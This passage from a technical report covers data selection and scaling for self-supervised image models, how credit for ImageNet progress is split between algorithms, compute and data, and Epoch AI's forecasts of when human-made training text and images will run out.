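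When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, larger models did no better than smaller ones. These models also trained for less time, processing about 390 million images compared with two billion, which may partly explain their lower scores. The shorter training is less likely to explain why size didn't help, since larger models did better even in short runs on JFT-3B.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of question:

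| Questions | Image-only, 1 billion parameters | Image-only, 7 billion | CLIP, 1 billion | CLIP, 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 71.1 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| Knowledge | 46.1 | 48.3 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| Text and charts | 23.3 | 31.4 | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| Visual detail and space | 55.6 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 55.4 |

CLIP learns from written captions, so its lead on text and charts isn't surprising. Longer training narrowed that gap. Fan and colleagues extended the largest image-only model's training from two billion images to eight billion, or about four passes over the dataset, and its score on text and charts rose from 31.4 to 39.4. General and knowledge scores barely moved, and the score on visual detail and space fell from 61.5 to 59.1. The gain on text and charts accounts for the entire 1.4-point rise in the average.

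After this longer training, the model scored 55.2, about the same as Google's SigLIP at the same resolution (55.4), although SigLIP had processed more than five times as many images. But the image-only model is about 17 times larger. Multiplying parameters by images suggests that it needed roughly three times the compute, even before counting its extra crops.

Fan and colleagues then changed the mix of images. They used a small vision-language model to find pictures containing charts, tables or documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection, or about 26 million images. A two-billion-parameter model trained on these alone, for the same two billion image presentations, scored 40.4 on text and charts. The same model trained on the full collection scored 26.8, and CLIP scored 36.1. Training on the selected images lowered the general score by two points. The results show that, for a particular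 use, training on 26 million suitable images can work better than training on two billion ordinary ones. They didn't train a CLIP model on the selected images, so the comparison doesn't show that captions are useless for reading charts.

### Choosing 1.7 billion images out of 17 billion

Meta's researchers took image selection much further in *DINOv3*, which describes an image-only model with seven billion parameters. They started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. An existing model, DINOv2, turned each image into a vector, and a clustering program grouped similar vectors into 200 million clusters. The program grouped those clusters into eight million larger ones, then repeated the process to get 800,000, 100,000 and finally 25,000. The researchers sampled evenly across this hierarchy to get 1.689 billion images.

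Suppose a pool contains 990,000 selfies and 10,000 pictures of orchids, and the training set has room for 20,000 images. Random sampling would pick about 200 orchids. Taking equal numbers from the two groups would include all 10,000. The hierarchy does this at several levels, balancing broad subjects and the finer groups within them.

The researchers also added public datasets, including ImageNet without its labels, and images from the pool that resembled those in chosen reference datasets. To test the selection, they trained a model on each collection for 200,000 steps. Paris retrieval, in the last column, measures how well the model finds other photographs of the same landmark.

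| Training images | ImageNet, linear (%) | ObjectNet (%) | iNaturalist species (%) | Paris retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to reference datasets | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Clustering raised accuracy on plant and animal species by 11 points and landmark retrieval by 22, but added only 0.6 points on ImageNet. At DINOv3's batch size of 4,096, each run processed about 820 million images, less than one pass over the clustered collection. Repetition therefore can't explain the difference in results between the unselected and clustered images, so the cause must be which images the model saw.

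The best ImageNet scores came from collections built partly around existing datasets. In the main run, one batch in ten contained only ImageNet images, so the model went through ImageNet about 320 times in a million steps. Yang and colleagues object that such selection produces strong benchmark results but may leave a model fragile on unfamiliar images. This is a fair objection to the ImageNet results, but it applies less to the clustered collection, which was not built around any benchmark and still improved species recognition and landmark retrieval.

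### How long training damages fine detail

Longer training can make a model better at classifying images but worse at segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of a scene. DINOv3's ImageNet accuracy kept rising during training, but its segmentation score began to fall after about 200,000 steps. Fan and colleagues' largest model showed the same pattern. Between two and eight billion images, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.0% to 86.5%, while its segmentation score fell from 49.1 to 42.1.

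DINOv3 traces the damage to the patch outputs. As training went on, these became more similar to the class token, which summarises the whole image, and held less information about their own location. A patch of a dog's ear could resemble unrelated patches of the background. This does little harm to a classifier that uses only the class token, but it does harm a program that uses the patches to draw the dog's outline.

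The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the model with an earlier version of itself whose patches were still distinct. Let $X_S$ be a table with one row for each patch output of the current model, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ the same table for the earlier version. The product $X_S X_S^{\top}$, called a Gram matrix, lists the similarity of every pair of patches. The added loss is

$$L_{Gram} = \lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \rVert_F^2,$$

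the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If an ear patch and a grass patch had a similarity of 0.1 in the earlier model and have 0.6 now, the pair adds $(0.6-0.1)^2 = 0.25$ each time it appears. The outputs themselves can still change as long as the similarities between them stay the same, so the model can go on learning.

The researchers introduced this loss only after a million steps, and it repaired most of the damage within another 10,000. Results improved when they gave the earlier model images at twice the resolution and then shrank its outputs, which made them smoother. The segmentation score rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. Earlier models from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked about equally well, but one from step one million did not, because its patches had already lost their detail. The training objective, not the images,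 therefore caused the decline.

### How close image-only models have come

The finished DINOv3 scored 88.4% on ImageNet with a linear classifier on frozen outputs. The best caption-trained model in the comparison, Meta's Perception Encoder, scored 89.3%, and the two tied at 90.4% on the corrected ReaL labels. On segmentation, DINOv3 scored 55.9, compared with 42.7 for the caption-trained SigLIP 2. Captions rarely mention where an object's edges lie, so training on them does little to teach a model to locate those edges.

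DINOv3's first million steps used batches of 4,096 images, as in the 2020 trial, so both models processed about 4.1 billion images, counting repeats. The difference of more than eight points on ImageNet came from a model about 80 times larger, a better training task and better-chosen images, but comparing the two experiments doesn't show how much each contributed.

Pixel prediction has caught up on some tasks too. Yang and colleagues trained Pixio, an improved MAE with 5.4 billion parameters, and used it to train a 631-million-parameter version. The smaller version estimated indoor depth with an error of 0.268, against 0.320 for a DINOv3 model with 841 million parameters. The two were about equal at segmentation, and DINOv3 did better on ImageNet.

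Captions are still useful because an image-only model can't match a picture to the word "beagle" until someone trains it with text. DINOv3's researchers did this with a separate text encoder after the image-only training. *TIPSv2* (2026) combines captions with image-only training tasks and reports better results than DINOv3 on four of six tests at the ViT-L size, despite using less data.

### Variety, selection and repetition

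Yang and colleagues tested whether image-only models simply need a certain number of images. If so, larger collections would help on every task until that number was reached. They trained the same kind of model on five collections, showing it about five billion images from each, counting repeats.

| Training images | Number | ImageNet, nearest neighbour (%) | Depth error | Segmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
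| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.2 | 0.395 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-21k | 13 million | 75.2 | 0.360 | 44.8 |
| YFCC (Flickr photographs) | 99 million | 59.2 | 0.345 | 44.6 |
| Web, unselected | 2 billion | 54.2 | 0.351 | 44.7 |
| Web, selected | from 2 billion | 59.5 | 0.321 | 46.8 |

No selection of images is best for every use. The smallest collection was best for ImageNet's own categories and worst for depth. Two billion unselected web images were no better for segmentation than 13 million from ImageNet-21k. The web images became the best source for depth and segmentation only after selection. Yang and colleagues kept each image with a probability that depended on how well an earlier model could reconstruct it, which removed most plain product photographs. They also removed many pictures of text, though such pictures had helped Fan and colleagues' model read charts.

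Training on more images can even lower accuracy when the total number of image presentations is fixed. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-B/16 with the teacher–student method on random subsets of seven image collections. A model trained on about 750,000 satellite images averaged 92.2% accuracy in nearest-neighbour tests after 200 million presentations, or about 270 passes through the subset. Training on all 51 million images, seen about four times each, gave 89.1%. On ImageNet, however, removing half of the images lowered accuracy by 4.7 points after 100 million presentations.

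The satellite result is surprising because a random subset contains roughly the same mix of scenes as the whole, so better selection can't explain it. The subset also did better with smaller and larger networks and with DINOv2's method, so the result probably doesn't depend on one setting, although each run used a single random seed. The size of the advantage is much less certain. It shrank from 3.1 points to 0.8 when a trained classifier replaced the nearest-neighbour test. The experiments also did not separate the effect of having fewer images from that of repeating them more often. Still, the result fits the earlier finding by Wickrema and colleagues that extra satellite images lowered a model's loss only slightly. Many satellite images show nearly the same ground, so a new one may add very little.

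Barseghyan and colleagues also used runs of up to 50 million presentations to fit a formula that allows smaller subsets to outperform larger ones, then tested it on longer runs. Its average error on the satellite results was 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 for a formula based on compute alone. On ImageNet, its error was 9.5 points, compared with 5.1 for the compute-only formula. A short experiment on one collection is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many images another will need.

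Training without labels made far more images usable, but people still decide which ones are worth using. Fan and colleagues filtered images using a model trained on text, and DINOv3's researchers used existing datasets as examples of what to look for. Anyone stating how much data such a model needs has to specify how many images, what kind, how they are selected and the intended task.

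## How much of ImageNet progress came from algorithms, compute and data

AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks, classified about 63% of ImageNet's test images correctly. ViT-H/14 reached 88.55% in 2020, with about 9,000 times as much training compute, more than 200 times as many images and eight years of better methods. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that algorithms contributed 43.7% of the improvement, compute 44.4% and data 11.9%. Forecasters need a split like this because algorithmic progress and growth in compute and data may not continue at the same rates. However, these percentages and the yearly rate of algorithmic progress derived from the same formula both depend heavily on which formula is used.

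### The compute needed to match AlexNet

The simplest way to measure progress in algorithms is to fix a level of accuracy and see how much compute newer networks need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five highest-scoring ones. They retrained well-known convolutional networks from public code and counted the training operations each one needed to reach that level. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means the required compute had halved about every 16 months.

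EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through ImageNet than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so it reduced total operations by only a factor of 4.3.

Small training choices affect these figures. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient, with no meaningful difference in their final accuracy. Further tuning of the newer networks could only have increased the saving, so the 44-fold estimate may be too low.

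Hernandez and Brown also used their result to estimate growth in effective compute, the amount of compute older methods would have needed to achieve the same performance. The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012, and by then algorithms had become 25 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy. Multiplying these figures gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. This assumes that the efficiency gain measured at AlexNet's scale also applies to runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. Hernandez and Brown called the estimate more speculative than the rest of their work.

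### A formula fitted to 124 models

Erdil and Besiroglu worked from published results instead of retraining anything. They fitted the top-1 accuracy $P$ of 124 ImageNet models with a product of two terms,

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ always lies between 0 and 1. $C$ stands for effective compute and $D$ for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale:

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,t + 0.154 \ln c,$$
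$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,t + 0.063 \ln n.$$

$t$ is the number of years since 2012, $c$ is training compute and $n$ is the number of distinct training images. Both $c$ and $n$ are measured as multiples of AlexNet's values, which were $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ operations and 1.28 million images.

For AlexNet, $t$ and both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives $0.709 \times 0.856$, or 60.7%. For ViT-H/14, eight years later, it gives $0.972 \times 0.907$, or 88.2%. Both are close to the real scores.

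The formula multiplies a compute term by a data term, so a shortage of data limits what compute can achieve. With unlimited compute, the compute term is 1 and accuracy equals the data term, which is 85.6% for AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012. When both terms are near 1, the error is roughly the sum of a part that shrinks with compute and a part that shrinks with data, similar to the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models.

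The formula represents algorithms only by date, with no terms for convolution, attention or augmentation. The 0.159 a year therefore reflects everything that raised accuracy over time apart from more compute and more images, including better tuning and any improvement in image quality. So the 43.7% is not an estimate of what transformers contributed.

### Sharing out the credit

The credit each input gets depends on the order in which the inputs change. If only the date moves from 2012 to 2020, predicted accuracy rises from 60.7% to 78.4%, a gain of 17.7 points. If compute increases first, accuracy reaches 77.8%, and then moving the date adds only 7.2 points. No order is naturally preferable, so Erdil and Besiroglu used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each input's contribution over all possible orders.

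With three inputs there are six orders. The rounded constants above give these gains, in percentage points, for the step from AlexNet to ViT-H/14:

| Order of changes | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms, compute, data | 17.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Algorithms, data, compute | 17.7 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Compute, algorithms, data | 7.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |
| Compute, data, algorithms | 7.1 | 17.1 | 3.4 |
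| Data, algorithms, compute | 18.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Data, compute, algorithms | 7.1 | 17.8 | 2.7 |
| Average | 12.5 | 12.1 | 3.0 |

The averages correspond to shares of 45%, 44% and 11%, close to the published ones.

The table also shows that algorithms and compute could largely replace each other. Either one alone would have added about 17 of the 27.5 points. The formula predicts that without any algorithmic progress after 2012, a model with ViT-H/14's compute and data would score only 7.1 points lower, about a quarter of the total gain. So a Shapley share of 44% doesn't mean that 44% of the improvement would have disappeared without new algorithms.

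The shares also depend on which two models are compared. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, which trained on the same images, algorithms account for 64.9% of the progress and compute for 35.1%. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-H/14, algorithms account for 35.2%, compute for 43.4% and data for 21.4%.

Data's share is the least certain of the three. Erdil and Besiroglu found that 124 models were too few to estimate the effect of data precisely, and their estimates were sometimes unrealistic until they added priors favouring moderate values. Controlled experiments also suggest that the share depends on the model. In the JFT-3B study by Zhai and colleagues, extra images helped ViT-L/16 far more than the tiny Ti/16.

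### Nine months or sixteen

In the formula, a year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to $C$, and doubling the compute adds $0.154 \ln 2$, or 0.107. Algorithmic progress therefore doubles effective compute in about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of their data and got a mean doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

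Over seven years, halving the required compute every 16 months, as the earlier study estimated, reduces it about 38-fold, while halving it every 8.95 months reduces it about 670-fold. But the ends of the interval around the 8.95-month estimate correspond to reductions of about 10-fold and 13-million-fold, so the estimate is far less precise than "nine months" suggests. The earlier estimate of 16 months is well within that interval, so the two studies don't really contradict each other.

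The halving time also depends on the target accuracy. According to the formula, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, compared with every 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.67 months (about 20 days) for 88%.

The limit that data places on accuracy explains the sudden change at high accuracy targets. With 1.28 million images, the formula puts this ceiling at 86.5% in 2016 and 86.7% in 2017. That small rise hardly affects the year's compute saving for a target of 60%. For a target of 84%, it increases the saving from about 2.8-fold to almost 5-fold, because getting close to the ceiling takes a lot of compute. No amount of compute can reach a target above the ceiling, so the saving looks enormous around the time the target first becomes possible.

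Hernandez and Brown had the same concern, so they repeated their measurement at the accuracy of ResNet-50 and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before. This fits the formula, in which the rate changes slowly at moderate accuracies and quickly only near the limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggested that the low AlexNet target made the earlier estimate too slow. But their formula gives 7.7 months for a similar target, so the target explains little of the gap. The choice of models may explain more. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks designed by automated search, probably including EfficientNet, the source of the 44-fold figure. They also used AlexNet's original result, while Hernandez and Brown used a newer version. That version probably started from better initial weights, which would make later progress look smaller.

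The estimate for data is even less certain. A year of algorithmic progress was worth about 1.5 times as many images, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.8 times, so there may have been no effect. This estimate is compatible with EfficientNet's 22-fold reduction in passes, because $n$ counts only distinct images and repeated passes count as compute. It is also weak evidence that methods failed to make better use of data. A regression on publication year could easily miss gains like those that Steiner and colleagues got from augmentation and regularisation, because those gains depend on model size and training length.

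The formula assumes that algorithms improved at the same rate every year. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because most of their models came from later years, and they had too few from earlier years to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warned against concluding that progress had been steady. A forecaster who extends the nine-month trend therefore relies on an assumption that the study didn't test.

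### Language-model gains that grow with scale

Both ImageNet studies describe algorithmic progress as reducing compute by the same factor for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this idea on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025. They compared methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an older one. If the older method uses compute $C$ and the new one reaches the same loss with $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$, which can change with scale.

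The experiments started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. A newer activation function, the nonlinear step between layers of multiplications, gave a gain of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a gain of 1.44, and the AdamW optimiser gave a gain of 1.67 over SGD. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

These modest gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 predicts a combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. The modern transformer's advantage over the 2017-style one stayed small as compute grew, because both improved at nearly the same rate.

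By contrast, the switch from LSTMs to transformers reduced compute more at the harder of two target losses. An LSTM is an older recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach the harder target of 4.4.

The fitted curves show why the gap grows. With an estimated floor of 1.9, they are

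$$L - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \quad \text{for the transformer,}$$
$$L - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \quad \text{for the LSTM.}$$

If the LSTM uses compute $C$ and the transformer uses $C/f(C)$, setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}.$$

A hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 3.6. That is roughly the step from 7.9 to 29.

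If the curves are extended to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, its advantage is about 77-fold. At 2023 levels, with transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, the advantage is 352-fold. Switching to Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between model and data adds another factor of 3.7. With the constant gains included, the total is 3,360-fold. The transformer and Hoffmann's rule together account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

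These extrapolations come from small models. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The largest transformer run used roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, so the 2023 figure requires extending the curves to tens of thousands of times more compute. A 25% smaller gap between the two exponents lowers the total to 485, and a 25% larger gap raises it to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ operations. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 put the total at 6,930, about twice the revised figure.

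The LSTMs may also have performed below their potential. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both architectures, but they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to guide them and acknowledged that better settings might narrow the gap. The growth from 7.9 to 29 is a measured difference between two tuned families of models. The 77 is a plausible extrapolation, and the 3,360 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

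### Why a yearly rate can include growth in compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers can rarely observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as a residual, the improvement left over after accounting for growth in compute. This works if each new method reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale. If the reduction grows with scale, running the same method with more compute also increases the residual. As compute grows, estimates then show algorithms improving steadily even in years when nobody invents a new one.

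Gundlach and colleagues give an example with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose a laboratory trains such models every year with exponentially growing compute and changes nothing else. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Both calculations are correct, but only the second measures how much the laboratory's own methods have improved.

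Published rates of algorithmic progress could depend heavily on how much compute is assumed. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling efficiency every eight months. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, calculated a doubling time of about seven months between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did historically. With compute held at $10^{18}$ operations, the doubling time is about 13 months, and almost all of the progress comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The 13-month figure may still overstate progress at fixed compute, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with scale in two studies Forethought cites.

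Progress might not slow by the same amount if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With fixed compute, they might have looked for other improvements and found some. We can't test this with the historical record, because compute grew throughout the period.

Other estimates have the same difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main analysis that a new method gives the same gain at every level of compute, and leaves testing this assumption to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites efficiency gains of two to six times a year for language models, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about six. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that existing estimates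 of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. In simulations of whether AI research could keep accelerating with fixed compute, uncertainty about this rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer.

### Do image results show the same pattern?

Image results support the general warning about scale, but they are much weaker evidence that an architectural advantage keeps growing with compute. Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months at one accuracy level and every 17 months at another, so there is no sign that savings grew with difficulty. But both targets were modest, and convolutional networks set all the records in that study.

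The same study includes a clearer example of why the scale of a comparison matters. VGG-11, a convolutional network that followed AlexNet, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy AlexNet could reach, but its final accuracy was higher. VGG-11 was therefore less efficient at AlexNet's level of accuracy, and no compute saving can be calculated for higher levels because AlexNet could not reach them.

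Vision transformers also do badly with very little compute. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a trial in which Andrej Karpathy limited a miniature vision transformer to the compute of a 1989 convolutional network, and it did not perform well. At much larger scale, the 2020 comparison included too few matched pairs to show whether the transformers' two- to fourfold advantage over ResNets grew with compute, and the later NFNets matched vision transformers with similar training compute. None of these results shows anything like a 77-fold advantage, or one that grows 3.6-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute.

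Some gains in image recognition shrink with scale. Data augmentation, for example, helps less when training uses more images and fewer passes over them, so no single compute-equivalent gain can describe its benefit.

A direct test would be to train an old image network and a modern one at many levels of compute, tune both with equal care, and compare how their performance changes as compute increases. Until someone does that, the nine-month figure is best read as the average pace of improvement over a decade when models were also growing. It may overstate the improvement from new methods at constant compute, but the image evidence doesn't show by how much.

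### The falling price of running models

A much faster rate now in circulation measures something different, the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to get various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

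The 13-fold annual fall is in the price of using a finished model, which excludes training compute, so it doesn't measure how quickly training becomes more efficient. The price can fall because chips get cheaper, competition cuts profit margins or providers run their models more efficiently. It can also fall because developers train small models that are cheap to run for longer, even if training compute stays the same or rises.

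Prices also fall unevenly. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

Other ways of measuring the price give very different answers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that posted prices per token for models of equal quality roughly halved each year. When Zhu tracked the price of the same model over time, as statistical agencies do for software, it fell by only about 10% a year. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use many more tokens per task.

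## Forecasts of when training data will run short

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that training compute for notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If laboratories follow the square-root rule for dividing compute between model and data, the amount of data they need grows by a factor of $\sqrt{4.1}$, or about 2.0, each year. The supply of text and photographs made by people grows far more slowly. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI published a widely cited forecast of when demand will catch up with supply, which they revised in 2024.

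### The 2022 forecast for text and images

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock of unlabelled text and images and projected the growth of training datasets to find the year when a single dataset would need the whole stock. They expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

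The 2022 paper "Will we run out of data?" projects demand for training data in two ways, by extending the past growth of datasets and by estimating how much data future compute budgets would require. The median date for running out of image data is 2046 under the first method and about 2039 under the second.

The first projection, for the growth of image datasets, has already proved too low. At the time of the forecast, image datasets were doubling in size every 41.5 months, and the largest held three billion images. Extending that rate from 2021 gives between six and seven billion images by 2025. Wang and colleagues trained on 100 billion image–text pairs that year, about 15 times as many. The projection of image supply remains untested, because nobody has come close to using all the world's photographs.

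The forecast date for running out of high-quality text has also passed. Fortune (2024) reported that the researchers moved their forecast for text to a later date partly because developers had learned to use their data better, sometimes by training on the same sources several times.

### Counting the text on the web

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) dealt mainly with text written by people and gave no new date for images. The researchers first used search results to estimate the size of Google's index, which Google does not publish. If a word appears on 1% of pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They repeated this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

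An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, so the index contains roughly

$$250 \text{ billion} \times 7{,}000 \div 4 \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}.$$

A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Filtering experiments suggested that, after removing duplicates, developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text without much loss of performance. Training on the same text repeatedly increases the effective supply. A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped this at five because higher values would take an impractical number of passes. Keeping 20% of the text and counting it four times turns 510 trillion tokens into about 410 trillion,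 so the two adjustments nearly cancel. The published estimate of the adjusted stock is about 300 trillion tokens, growing to around 400 trillion by the time models need all of it.

The revision also stopped separating high-quality from low-quality text. By 2024, models trained on carefully filtered web pages had outperformed those trained on human-curated collections. Much of the delay in the forecast date therefore comes from a change in what counts as usable text.

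### From stock to date

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models and found that datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year. They also used the estimate of six operations per parameter per token, together with Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. With $C = 6ND$ and $D = 20N$, the data required is

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}.$$

They gave the two projections equal weight. The largest datasets of 2024 had around ten trillion tokens, so demand had to grow about 40-fold to reach 400 trillion. The time this takes depends on the growth rate:

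| Yearly growth in data | Where the rate comes from | Years to grow 40-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0-fold | compute growing 4.1-fold, square-root rule | 5.2 |
| 2.2-fold | compute growing 5-fold, square-root rule | 4.6 |
| 2.4-fold | past datasets, 2024 revision | 4.2 |
| 3.7-fold | past datasets, a separate Epoch AI estimate | 2.8 |

The 5-fold figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the largest language models since 2020. The 3.7-fold figure, also from Epoch AI, is higher than the square-root rule predicts, as one would expect if developers train models on more data than the rule prescribes.

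The revised forecast put the median date at 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Large errors in the estimated stock of data hardly change it. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays the date by less than ten months, and multiplying it by ten delays it by about two years and seven months. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding private posts and messages would delay the date by only about a year and a half, and training on them would be a serious breach of privacy. The forecast depends much more on the assumption that demand keeps growing exponentially.

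### The text forecast in 2026

The compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check of the forecast. Training took nearly $10^{27}$ operations, according to *The New York Times*, as cited in Parekh's *AI Loops 101* (2026). Under the formula above, that corresponds to about 58 trillion tokens, or a seventh of the projected stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected models to need the whole stock at $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, about 50 times as much compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold to 5-fold a year, models would reach that level in two and a half to three years, in 2029.

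The trend therefore roughly matches the forecast, perhaps running a year behind its median. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as Hoffmann's ratio, they reach the limit at about $6 \times 10^{27}$ operations, which could happen by early 2028. But some of GPT-6 Astra's compute probably went into later stages of training on model-generated text, which would leave more of the human-written stock unused.

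Using up the stock would not necessarily stop progress. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, told Fortune that "there is a serious bottleneck here", but the 2024 paper concluded that developers would probably get past it. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, which by the square-root rule means about 32 times as much data. Epoch thought that finding this much might be challenging but should be possible with generated data and other media. Data Stewards notes that the *AI Index Report 2026* still cites the older window of 2026 to 2032.

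### Are image datasets growing at the same rate?

The largest reported image collections grew from 300 million images in 2017 to 100 billion in 2025. This 333-fold increase averages about 2.1-fold a year, very close to the 2.0-fold that the square-root rule gives.

The match is probably a coincidence. The 2017 collection had category labels and the 2025 one had web captions, which are much easier to gather in bulk. Two data points can't establish a trend, and companies may hold larger collections they have not described. The rule also comes from language models, while most image encoders in large systems have stayed at around 400 million parameters or fewer.

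The 2024 revision includes a rough count of the world's images. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that people had been taking one or two trillion photographs a year for ten years. To compare images with text, they counted each image as 30 tokens, a middle value between an earlier estimate of about three and the hundreds that image encoders often use. Their total of 300 trillion tokens corresponds to ten trillion images.

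A stock of ten trillion photographs is 100 times the size of the largest reported dataset. If demand grows 2.1-fold a year, it would reach that limit in about six years. That would be 2031, earlier than either median forecast from 2022. This date is very uncertain. The stock includes photographs that never leave a phone, so the usable supply may be far smaller. Demand could also stop growing long before then, since Wang and colleagues found no significant gain on standard tests from increasing the data from ten billion to 100 billion image-text pairs.

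### Repeating data and changing the size of the model

A laboratory that runs out of new text but not compute can keep the dataset fixed and enlarge the model. In Hoffmann's formula, if the two exponents are equal, the model term and the data term each make up half of the reducible loss at the best division of compute. Even an infinitely large model removes only the model term, so enlarging the model from that point can at most halve the reducible loss. When the model and dataset grow together, the reducible loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.15}$, so halving it that way takes about $2^{1/0.15}$, or 100, times as much compute.

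Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar figure by calculating the loss for a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens. They found that training ever-larger models on that stock could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute, but would actually require 100 to 1,000 times more. They thought progress could continue this way, at a slowing pace, for another three to six years before a plateau.

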